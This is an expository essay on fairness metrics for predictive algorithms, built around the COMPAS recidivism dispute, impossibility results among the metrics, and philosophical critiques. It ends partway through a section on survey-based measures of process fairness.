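# Beyond distributive fairness metrics: procedural and structural concerns in algorithmic decision-making

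## What fairness metrics measure

Researchers in algorithmic fairness, including computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers, study whether people are treated fairly when institutions use predictive algorithms to help make decisions. These algorithms learn from records of past cases to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to repay a loan, an applicant to do well in a job, or a defendant to commit another crime. Banks, employers and courts use these estimates when deciding who gets a loan, an interview or release before trial. Researchers usually check such a system with a fairness metric, a statistic that compares the system's results for different groups, such as Black and white defendants. Most common metrics are distributive, meaning that an algorithm counts as fair if it distributes some good, burden or error rate across the groups in a specified way.

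Critics argue that these metrics miss two problems. An algorithm can spread its errors evenly and still reach its results by a procedure that nobody should have to accept, and it can also rest on social arrangements that are themselves unjust. These problems are easiest to see in the case that made the metrics famous, a dispute over software used in American courts.

### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe built COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, officials in many US states and localities consult it when they set bail, pass sentence or grant parole. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions, some answered by the defendant and the rest from criminal records. Race is not one of the inputs.

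In May 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that the tool's mistakes fell much harder on Black defendants than on white ones. Its reporters had obtained the scores of everyone whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014, and had matched them to later criminal records. As they explain in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, and any score above "low" (5 or more) as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They had two years of records for 7,214 people. For the two largest groups the results were these:

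| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated medium or high risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated medium or high risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge on the fourth and fifth rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher-risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have been rated lower-risk.

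Northpointe replied by pointing to the last row, which shows that a higher-risk rating proved right about equally often in both groups. Other researchers found that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Chouldechova (2017) reanalysed the Broward data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and found that both sides' figures were correct. A given score corresponded to roughly the same risk for both races, but the gap in errors persisted wherever she set the cut-off for "high risk", and even among people with few prior offences who were charged only with a misdemeanour. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants after adjusting for age, sex, prior record and type of charge.

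*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its dataset, which inflated the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The rearrest rates in the table and the figures in its last row are therefore too high. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the error rates that ProPublica criticized.

ProPublica answered Northpointe that the test might serve its customers, mainly judges, but that things looked very different to a defendant it had wrongly classed as a future criminal. This fairly describes their disagreement. A judge who sees a defendant's rating wants to know how likely that person is to reoffend. A defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to rate him as high risk anyway. These are different conditional probabilities, and there is no guarantee that both will be equal across groups at the same time.

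### Four metrics

The metrics are easier to tell apart with some notation. Let Y = 1 if a person has the outcome the algorithm is meant to predict (here, reoffending) and Y = 0 if not. Let D = 1 if the algorithm flags the person and D = 0 if not. Let S be the person's score, from 0 to 1, and let G be the person's group, a or b. P(X | Z) is the probability of X among cases where Z holds.

Demographic parity is the requirement that each group receive positive decisions at the same rate:

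P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

A "positive" decision is the one the algorithm is designed to select people for, such as a job offer or a warning flag. COMPAS fails demographic parity because its rate of positive decisions is 59% for one group and 35% for the other. The formula does not include the outcome Y, so whether demographic parity holds does not depend on who goes on to reoffend. Chouldechova finds it well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may call for proportional intake, but hard to justify for predictions of crime.

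Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), brings the outcome in:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1

With y = 0, this makes the false positive rates equal (the share of people without the outcome whom the algorithm wrongly flags). With y = 1, it also makes the false negative rates equal (the share of people with the outcome whom the algorithm wrongly passes over). The Stanford Encyclopedia entry misdefines the false positive rate by dividing the wrong flags by everyone the algorithm flagged, instead of by everyone without the outcome. That gives the share of flags that are wrong, which Northpointe had shown to be nearly equal across groups, so ProPublica would have had no finding under that definition.

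Predictive parity turns the condition around. A positive prediction must be right equally often in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b)

The probability on each side is the positive predictive value (PPV). COMPAS comes close to equal PPVs, with 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires equal reoffending rates among people the algorithm does not flag. COMPAS does slightly worse on this requirement, since 35% of Black defendants with a low score had a new arrest, compared with 29% of white defendants.

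Calibration within groups applies to scores rather than to yes-or-no flags. In each group, the share of people with a given score who have the outcome must equal that score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) = s

If the tool gives a set of people a score of 0.7, then 70% of the Black people and 70% of the white people in that set reoffend. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so the 2016 dispute concerned a weaker version of this condition, which requires only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups.

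A court that turns calibrated scores into decisions can lose predictive parity, although many authors treat calibration and predictive parity as the same idea. Suppose the court detains everyone who scores 0.5 or above. If the detained members of group a mostly score around 0.9 and those of group b around 0.6, the predictions behind detention are correct far more often in group a, even though every score was accurate. Benger and Ligett point out that this happens even when the scores are the true probabilities. They propose a decision rule that treats the groups' scores differently and decides some cases at random.

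### Why the metrics conflict

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people. In group A 500 people will reoffend, and in group B 200 will, so the base rates (the share of each group that will reoffend) are 50% and 20%. A tool flags 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and in each group 80% of the people it flags will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
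| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

The tool satisfies predictive parity, and its false negative rate is 20% in both groups. Yet people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged if they belong to group A. In both groups, the tool makes one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Group A contains more reoffenders, so its members receive more correct flags and therefore more wrong ones, and the wrong flags are spread over fewer people who will not reoffend.

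Chouldechova put the relation into one equation, with p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, only the first factor can differ, and it does whenever the base rates differ. The exception is a tool that never flags anyone by mistake, because its PPV is 1, which makes the middle factor and therefore the product zero for both groups.

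Equalizing the false positive rates here makes the tool worse by another measure. One way to do it is to flag another 120 people in group B who will not reoffend, which raises that group's rate to 20% but leaves only half of its flags correct. Another is to flag fewer people in group A. To lower that group's rate to 5% while keeping 80% of its flags correct, the tool could flag only 125 people, 100 of them reoffenders, and would miss the other 400 reoffenders. Chouldechova did the same calculation for COMPAS. For Black defendants to have the same false positive rate and predictive value as white defendants, the tool would have to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend.

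The trouble does not come from the cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They required calibration within groups together with two conditions of balance: reoffenders must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who do not reoffend. Their proof is short enough to run on the two groups above. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of its reoffenders. Call the average score of non-reoffenders x and that of reoffenders y; balance makes x and y the same in both groups. Then

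Group A: 500x + 500y = 500

Group B: 800x + 200y = 200

which simplify to x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every reoffender scores 1 and everybody else scores 0. In other words, only a perfect predictor can meet all three conditions. Had the base rates been equal, the two equations would have been one and the same, and an imperfect score could have satisfied them. Perfect prediction and equal base rates are the only two exceptions. The proof makes no mention of a computer, and it binds a judge who estimates risk from experience as much as it binds COMPAS.

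How much this matters in practice depends on how exact the equality has to be. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that near-equality on all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates, but this still allows some prediction error and some difference in base rates. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues reasoned that practitioners would often accept a gap of a few percentage points. When they allowed such a gap in tests on five real datasets, they found large sets of models with close to equal false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values, even where base rates differed moderately. A limit on how many people the institution could select often helped.

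Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out how large the conflict is in a given case. For a score that is accurate for the population as a whole, a weighted sum of the departures from calibration and from balance equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how much the groups differ. That measure is the group's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. In the worked example, group A makes up 71% of the reoffenders and 38% of the rest, a difference of 33 points. Improving the predictions therefore shrinks the total, but if accuracy stays the same, a designer can only move unfairness from one metric to another. Departures in opposite directions can cancel out in the sum even though both still affect people.

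Adding more metrics does not solve the problem. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved that a model can pass any finite list of fairness criteria and still fail another if the two groups' data differ at all. They count any statistical difference between the groups as potential unfairness, but such a difference does not by itself show that anyone has a legitimate complaint. They also note that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once.

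Someone therefore has to choose which fairness metric to use. The maxim that like cases deserve like treatment does not settle the choice because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry observes, each side in the COMPAS dispute could appeal to it. Two people can be alike in that neither will reoffend, or in that they have the same risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases the choice on how the prediction is used. When a flag leads to a closer look, as in medical screening, missed cases may matter most. When it leads to detention, a false positive means jailing someone who would not have offended, so the case for equal false positive rates is stronger. A doctor who applies a single threshold to a clinical score needs the score to be calibrated.

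### What the metrics distribute

These metrics all calculate some quantity for each group and compare the results. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2022) argues that this ties most of them to distributive justice, the part of political philosophy concerned with how institutions share out benefits and burdens. She distinguishes between material and computational goods. Material goods are what people ordinarily want from an institution, such as loans and jobs, while computational goods are properties of the algorithm's performance, such as accuracy and freedom from error. Demographic parity in lending concerns the distribution of loans, a material good. ProPublica examined the distribution of a computational good when it compared COMPAS's error rates by race. Kasirzadeh also counts calibration as distributive, reasoning that it governs how risk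 scores fall across groups, though whether it distributes anything is open to dispute.

People care about computational goods largely because material goods follow from them. Chouldechova quantifies this link for a simple sentencing rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between the two groups equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If sentences ranged from zero to twelve months, the rates that ProPublica measured would give Black defendants who do not reoffend sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than those of white defendants who do not reoffend.

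### Three questions about one bail decision

Suppose a judge detains a man before trial because a tool rated him high risk, and the tool has the same false positive and false negative rates for Black and white defendants. The distributive question is how detention, release and errors are spread across the two groups. The tool is fair by the standard of equalized odds.

The man's score might also be high partly because his father has a criminal record. Using the father's record may improve the prediction, and may do so equally for both races, leaving the error rates as even as before. The man can still object that a court should not jail him for what his father did. His objection is procedural because it concerns how the court decides, which includes what information it uses and whether he can learn its reasons and answer them. It is also non-comparative, because he claims that the court treated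 him worse than he is owed, regardless of how it treated anyone else. Showing him that white defendants with convicted fathers fare just as badly would not answer it. COMPAS invites the same sort of objection, since Northpointe kept its calculations secret and, as ProPublica noted, neither defendants nor the public could see what might be driving the disparity in scores.

Even if the tool left out the father's record and used only the man's own arrests, with everything open to inspection, arrest records would still depend on where the police go as well as on who breaks the law. The outcome in the Broward data was a new arrest, which Chouldechova warns is a poor stand-in for a new offence. According to the FBI figures she cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If they catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, a test of fairness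 on such data can mislead. In the worked example, 500 people might reoffend in each group, but the police might patrol group A's streets heavily and arrest all 500, while arresting only 200 in group B. The records would then show base rates of 50% and 20%, and every number in the table could stay the same. Equalizing the error rates would not help, because undetected offenders in group B would appear in the records as people who did not reoffend.

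Better records would fix part of this problem but would not answer structural questions about the social arrangements behind the decision, such as why the police watch one neighbourhood so much more closely than another and why, if rates of offending do differ, they came to differ. Kasirzadeh takes the idea of structural injustice from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who used it to describe social processes, mostly within accepted rules, that put large groups under threat of domination or deprivation while giving others more options. On what the textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* calls the narrow view, equality of opportunity requires a court to treat two defendants with the same record the same way. The broad view concerns whether society lets people of similar ability and ambition reach similar success, so applying it would also require knowing how each defendant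 came by that record.

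## The case for judging algorithms by who gets what

Anyone who has an algorithm's predictions, a record of later outcomes and each person's group can calculate a fairness metric without seeing the algorithm itself, which its owner may be keeping secret. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) gives this as one reason for the metrics' appeal. ProPublica, for example, could measure COMPAS's error rates without seeing Northpointe's calculations. A court can calculate the same metrics for judges' own forecasts and compare a tool with the judges it would assist. A regulator can also write a metric into a rule, for instance by capping the gap between two groups' error rates, and then check whether a company has complied.

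Metrics also expose disparities that nobody intended. *Designing equitable algorithms* describes a model that estimates diabetes risk to decide whom to screen. If its designers leave out race and ethnicity, nearly 14% of Asian patients miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, while about 9% of white patients get one whose expected costs outweigh its benefits. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, describes a similar problem in hiring. Fewer women than men have held leading positions, so employers have less data on successful women, and their predictions about female applicants are less reliable. This can happen even when employers aren't prejudiced, and comparing results by group is the obvious way to find it.

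The best-known evidence that attention to outcomes can improve decisions is a simulation of bail in New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on past cases to rank defendants by risk. They then estimated what would have happened if the courts had jailed the defendants it ranked riskiest instead of those the judges chose. Crime, which here mainly meant failing to appear in court (the risk that New York law told judges to consider), would have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the courts could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. They could have made such gains while also reducing racial disparities.

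The simulation had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues did this by comparing strict judges with lenient ones who had similar caseloads, which indicated how much crime the strict judges prevented by jailing more people. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) later supported the simulation's findings, estimating that at least 20% of the city's judges made systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct. Both studies compare judges with an algorithm only hypothetically, though, and judges who receive a score in court can ignore it.

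Someone who accepts these arguments still has to choose a metric, because no imperfect tool can satisfy every metric when base rates differ. The metrics' defenders disagree about which one to choose.

### People, coins and rooms

Hedden argues that fairness requires at most one of these metrics, calibration within groups. He asks whether an algorithm is unfair to people because of their group. He describes an algorithm that is plainly fair in this sense and checks which metrics it fails. If a fair algorithm can fail a metric, fairness does not require that metric.

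In his example, each person receives a coin at random. The coins are weighted differently, and each has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into room A or room B. To predict whose coin will land heads, the algorithm uses the number on each person's label as their risk score and predicts heads whenever it is above 0.5. It ignores the room and uses only the relevant fact, and no other method could be expected to do better.

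Hedden puts 20 people in each room and supposes that the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
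| Predictions of heads that prove right | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The algorithm fails ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden collects from the literature, including demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and both balance conditions in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's theorem. It cannot fail the eleventh, calibration within groups, because a coin labelled 0.75 has a 75% chance of heads in either room.

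People in room B are harder to predict because their coins are all close to even, while most of room A's coins are lopsided. Even the best possible predictor therefore makes more mistakes in room B. Unequal base rates don't explain the difference, since half the people in each room get heads.

To answer the obvious objection that coins are nothing like crimes, Hedden varies the example. Suppose an algorithm gives every defendant a score equal to their real probability of reoffending, and someone then sends the defendants at random into two rooms. The same failures can occur. Past injustice may have shaped the defendants' risks, but the algorithm still does not wrong anyone because of the room they are in. Hedden grants that race, unlike a room, has been a basis of oppression and influences how people live, but he replies that a single fair case that violates a metric is enough to show that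 the metric is not a necessary condition for fairness.

The logic is sound, but the conclusion is narrow. Even if fairness does not require a metric in every case, it may still require it when the groups are races and the decision is whether to jail someone. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarizes a similar reply to Hedden, that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints.

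Hedden argues briefly for calibration: without it, the same score would be evidence of a higher risk for one group than for another, and anyone relying on the score would in effect be treating people differently because of their group. Still, he says only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects even this weaker claim, arguing that we do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring and have no good reason to hold algorithms to a different standard.

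Models may also achieve calibration too easily for it to be reassuring. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt showed in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that in many settings a model trained only for accuracy is close to calibrated for each group. If calibration were the only statistical requirement, many developers would meet it without trying to.

In other settings, calibration conflicts with the popular idea that a fair algorithm should be blind to a person's group. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance. An algorithm can then give calibrated scores only by using the room. Hedden would rather give up blindness than calibration, and the diabetes model shows why someone might agree with him.

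### Tracking base rates

The philosopher Benjamin Eva thinks that calibration within groups is too strict a requirement. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking* (2022), he proposed a looser condition, that the difference between two groups' average scores must match the difference between their base rates. A lender's algorithm should not rate white applicants as safer on average than Black applicants if both groups default equally often.

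Eva's case against calibration concerns an algorithm that scores drivers by their credit rating alone. The four groups are of equal size:

| Driver | Actual risk | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

The scores are not calibrated by age. Old drivers who score 5% are safer than young drivers with the same score, but old drivers who score 10% are more dangerous than young ones who do. Yet young and old drivers have the same average risk (3.75%) and the same average score (7.5%), so base-rate tracking holds. Eva concludes that the algorithm is fair to both age groups, because the advantage it gives young drivers at 5% makes up for the advantage it gives old drivers at 10%.

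Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, doubts that many people would share this intuition. An old driver with good credit gets the same score as a young driver who is 50% riskier, and it is little comfort to her that the scores of old drivers with bad credit understate their risk. The algorithm also separates young drivers by credit rating, which makes no difference to their risk.

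*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proved that base-rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration. If a group's scores are calibrated, each score equals the share of people with that score who have the outcome, so the group's average score must equal its base rate. The reverse does not hold, as the example of the drivers shows.

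Stewart and Eva prove that the weaker condition also conflicts with equalized odds outside trivial cases. The earlier example, with base rates of 50% in group A and 20% in group B, shows how this happens for scores. If people who will not reoffend have an average score of x in both groups, and people who will reoffend have an average score of y in both, then group A's average is 0.5x + 0.5y and group B's is 0.8x + 0.2y, a difference of 0.3(y − x). Base-rate tracking requires that difference to be 0.3, so y − x = 1, which only a perfect predictor can achieve.

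The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also questions the intuition behind Eva's second requirement, that differences in risk must show up in scores. Airports scan everyone's bags, although some passengers are more likely than others to be carrying something forbidden. Many people consider this fair because it ignores differences in risk.

### One score, many groups

Hu's main target is the claim that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whatever group a person belongs to. Everybody belongs to many groups at once. In her example, an algorithm gives a large number of people a risk score of 8, and they fall into eight subgroups of equal size. The table shows how many in each subgroup have the predicted outcome:

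| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The average risk is 80% for both Black and white people and at each age, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. It is not calibrated by sex, because the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a white woman of 20 with a score of 8. Her risk is 80% if we think of her as white or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we think of her as a woman, and 70% if we take all three facts together. A judge cannot tell from calibration by race which of these figures to believe.

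Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many classes, each class gives a different probability, and it is unclear which one is right for that person. Calibrating the score for more groups helps but cannot fully solve the problem. If ten people have a score of 0.7 and seven of them reoffend, the other three form a group that scored 0.7 and never reoffended. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group someone could pick out this way. Hu adds that anyone who knew the right class for each person could look up that person's risk directly and would not need calibration.

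A defender of calibration can instead claim only that scores are as informative for white people as a group as they are for Black people as a group. Hu thinks this gives up most of what made calibration attractive, since it implies nothing about the meaning of an individual's own score. The weaker claim is still useful, because if scores are calibrated by race, an official who knows a person's score learns nothing more about the risk from race alone. In Hu's table, however, race does add information once the official also knows the person's sex. Among women with a score of 8, the rate is 70% for Black women and 65% for white women.

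The objection therefore weakens the case that calibration guarantees each person fair treatment. Calibration may still be useful for checking a tool, and Hu leaves open whether it is connected to fairness in some other way. She raises the same objection to base-rate tracking, because a group's base rate is no more reliable as a guide to an individual member's risk.

### Whether calibration distributes anything

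Hedden's argument gives a reason to doubt Kasirzadeh's view that calibration is distributive. On Hedden's account, calibration concerns what a score is evidence of. When 70% of the people who score 0.7 go on to reoffend, the score has proved accurate, but nothing has been distributed among them.

Hinsch goes further and assigns the metrics to two different kinds of justice. He argues that procedural fairness rests on a single formal criterion, equal predictive values across groups, and that gaps in error rates belong to distributive justice. His argument starts from what a decision-maker can know. A bank cannot apply its false positive rate directly to an applicant, because that rate covers only reliable borrowers and the bank does not yet know whether she is one. It does know that the algorithm flagged her. Hinsch therefore holds that the bank should use all the evidence it has and ask how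 often such flags are wrong, which is what predictive value measures.

Hinsch considers the strongest case on the other side, an airline passenger who knows he is not carrying a bomb. For this passenger, the chance of being wrongly flagged is the false positive rate. But the security staff do not know what he knows, and Hinsch denies that they must always act on what a passenger knows about himself. ProPublica and Northpointe had already disagreed in the same way.

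Error rates still matter to Hinsch, but for another reason. A procedure that treats individuals fairly can still leave very few women in senior management, which society may have good grounds to object to. It can also impose burdens out of proportion to its benefits. For example, a poor credit rating caused by frequent moves may harm someone with a low income far more than a well-paid professional.

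Hinsch regards equal predictive values as an indisputable requirement, but an algorithm can violate it while using good evidence fairly. In Hedden's example, predictions of heads are right 75% of the time in room A and 60% of the time in room B, so by Hinsch's single criterion the coin algorithm discriminates. Yet it uses every label in the same way, and it is hard to say whom it has treated unequally.

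Even so, Hedden and Hinsch weaken the critics' premise that the metrics are all distributive and therefore have nothing to do with procedure. At least some of the metrics concern how an official should interpret evidence, which is part of how a decision is made.

The critics can restate their point without the label. A metric uses only predictions, outcomes and group membership, so it leaves out the complaint of the defendant whose score reflects his father's criminal record. Hinsch's criterion could not support him either, because it treats a characteristic as relevant if it helps to predict the outcome, whether or not it causes it. Hedden allows that fairness may impose further conditions on an algorithm's inner workings, and no statistic about the algorithm's results can show whether it meets them.

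### Which distribution the metrics serve

Even when a metric does concern distribution, its users still need to say what distribution would be just. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) compares common metrics with the main theories in political philosophy. Some theories hold that people should get what they deserve. Others call for equal shares, enough for everyone (sufficiency), or helping the worst-off first (priority). Kuppler and colleagues argue that metrics based on equality of opportunity suit only the theories based on what people deserve.

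One of their examples is an employment office that offers training to people who seem likely to remain out of work. Suppose that discrimination by employers would leave 60 of 100 women unemployed but only 40 of 100 men, and that there are 100 training places. Demographic parity gives 50 places to each sex, so even if the predictions are otherwise perfect, ten places go to men who do not need training instead of women who do. Kuppler and colleagues trace demographic parity to luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off because of bad luck they are not responsible for. That may be a reason to ignore a difference between the sexes when the office is rewarding merit, but the office has to take the difference into account when it is responding to need.

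Kuppler and colleagues conclude that prediction and decision are separate tasks. The prediction should describe the world accurately, including its injustices, and moral judgments should enter through the rule for allocating places. They also object that equalized odds allows a much higher error rate for people who will remain unemployed than for people who will find work, as long as each rate is the same for men and women. They see no reason why some people should get less reliable predictions than others.

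Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, explain the mismatch differently. Theories of justice usually specify what each individual should have, while the metrics compare groups. The paper suggests that a metric measures how departures from the just distribution are spread across groups. It calls an unfair pattern of departures a structural injustice, a much narrower use of the term than Young's.

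In one of their examples, every student in a class deserves a B, but the teacher gives a B to everyone in a large group and a C to everyone in a small one. The grades are nearly right overall, and only comparing the two groups reveals the bias. In another example, a bank clerk decides on loans by tossing a coin. Both groups get loans at the same rate, so a group metric shows no problem, even though many people who could repay are refused and others get loans they cannot repay. A very poor distribution can therefore still score well on a group metric.

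What counts as a departure depends on the theory. If each patient needs a whole pill to recover, half a pill is as bad as none, and the right comparison is how many people in each group get less than a whole one. If the position of the worst-off matters most, average pay in each group may be the wrong figure, and one should look at who is at the bottom. On this account the metrics have a definite use, but only after someone has settled what people ought to have.

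### Error gaps as grounds for suspicion

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends attention to error rates without claiming that fairness requires them to be equal. She argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns what we do to people. She therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which indicates how a tool balances the two kinds of mistake. On ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the false positive rate was about 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about half of it for white defendants, so the tool leaned towards overestimating risk for Black defendants and underestimating it for white defendants.

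According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Babic and Johnson King use the same ratio to judge whether a decision-maker cares equally about each group. Like Hellman, they regard a difference in the ratio as a sign of unfairness that further facts could explain away. That caution is necessary because the ratio is 3 in Hedden's room A and 1 in room B, yet nobody in either room has a grievance.

Outside such an example, Hellman thinks a difference in the ratio is good reason to suspect one of two problems. The data may be biased, as arrest records can be. Or the data may be accurate but reflect an earlier wrong, and acting on them carries that wrong forward. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. The ratio cannot show which problem is present, or whether either is. To find out, someone has to examine where the data came from and how the people in them came to differ.

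Hellman's preferred remedy is to make the predictions more accurate, which may mean letting the algorithm use race. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending better among white defendants than among Black defendants. An algorithm that uses race could then count unstable housing against white defendants and disregard it for Black defendants. Hellman argues that American law permits more of this than many designers assume.

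## Grgić-Hlača and colleagues: fairness in the information a decision uses

Hellman would let an algorithm use race where that makes its predictions more accurate. Many people would object to a court using a defendant's race however much it improved accuracy, just as the man in the earlier bail example objected to a score that reflected his father's criminal record. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018) measured such objections. They asked members of the public which facts about a person an algorithm may fairly use, and scored each algorithm by the share of respondents who accepted every fact it used.

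Computer scientists call these facts features. A classifier is an algorithm that sorts cases into classes, such as likely and unlikely reoffenders. The paper's distinction between fair outcomes and fair processes comes from research on organizations.

### Four concerns about a feature

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues name four concerns that outcome metrics overlook. People may care whether a feature reflects the person's own choices, as prior offences do and age or race does not, and whether anyone can measure it reliably. A lender can count an applicant's past bankruptcies more reliably than it can assess her opinions about bankruptcy. Using a feature may also invade the person's privacy, and the feature may help predict the outcome without having any causal connection to it.

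Judging any of this requires background knowledge that the data seldom contain. A file on past defendants may list their ages and prior offences, but it doesn't show that they chose to commit the offences and didn't choose their ages. Comparing error rates doesn't require this knowledge. Antidiscrimination law singles out some features, such as race and sex, but it treats each feature as either sensitive or not, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues wanted a scale instead.

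Their solution was to survey people. They think people understand quite well whether a feature is chosen, reliable, private or relevant, but are bad at predicting how using it will change an algorithm's results, which researchers can work out from the data. They therefore asked respondents whether it is fair to use each feature, and then whether it would be fair if the feature made the predictions more accurate, or if it made them less even across groups.

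### Three measures of process fairness

The process fairness of a classifier is the share of people who judge every feature it uses fair to use. Let R be the people who answer the survey, F the set of features the classifier uses, and R(f) the people who consider feature f fair before they know anything about its effects. The paper defines three versions:

feature-apriori fairness of F = |⋂ R(f)| / |R|

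feature-accuracy fairness of F = |⋂ A(f)| / |R|

feature-disparity fairness of F = |⋂ D(f)| / |R|

Here ⋂ gives the people who belong to the set for every feature in F, and the bars give the number of people. If f makes the predictions more accurate, A(f) is the set of people who consider it fair on that condition; otherwise, A(f) is R(f). Disparity means differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates. If f increases disparity, D(f) is the set of people who consider it fair despite the increase; otherwise, D(f) is R(f).

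The researchers test whether f has such an effect by comparing a classifier that uses only f with one that uses no features. They count the effect if it is at least 5% of the difference between using no features and using all of them.

Suppose five people rate whether it is fair to use each of three features of a defendant. Raters 1 to 4 accept the number of prior offences, raters 1 and 2 accept age, and raters 2 to 4 accept the juvenile record.

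| Features used | Raters who accept all of them | Feature-apriori fairness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.0 |
| Prior offences | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.8 |
| Prior offences, juvenile record | 2, 3, 4 | 0.6 |
| Prior offences, age | 1, 2 | 0.4 |
| All three | 2 | 0.2 |

Averaging the ratings would make the result look much better, at 60% support per feature, even though only rater 2 accepts all three features.

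The other two versions can change these scores. If age makes the predictions more accurate and rater 3 would accept it on that condition, the feature-accuracy fairness of prior offences and age is 0.6. If age also widens the gap in error rates and rater 2 would reject it for that reason, the feature-disparity fairness of the two features is 0.2.

### Searching for the best set of features

Adding a feature can never raise a classifier's process fairness, because raters may object to the new feature, and those who already objected to another feature still count as objecting. The paper defines unfairness as 1 minus fairness, so unfairness is monotone, meaning that it rises or stays the same with each added feature.

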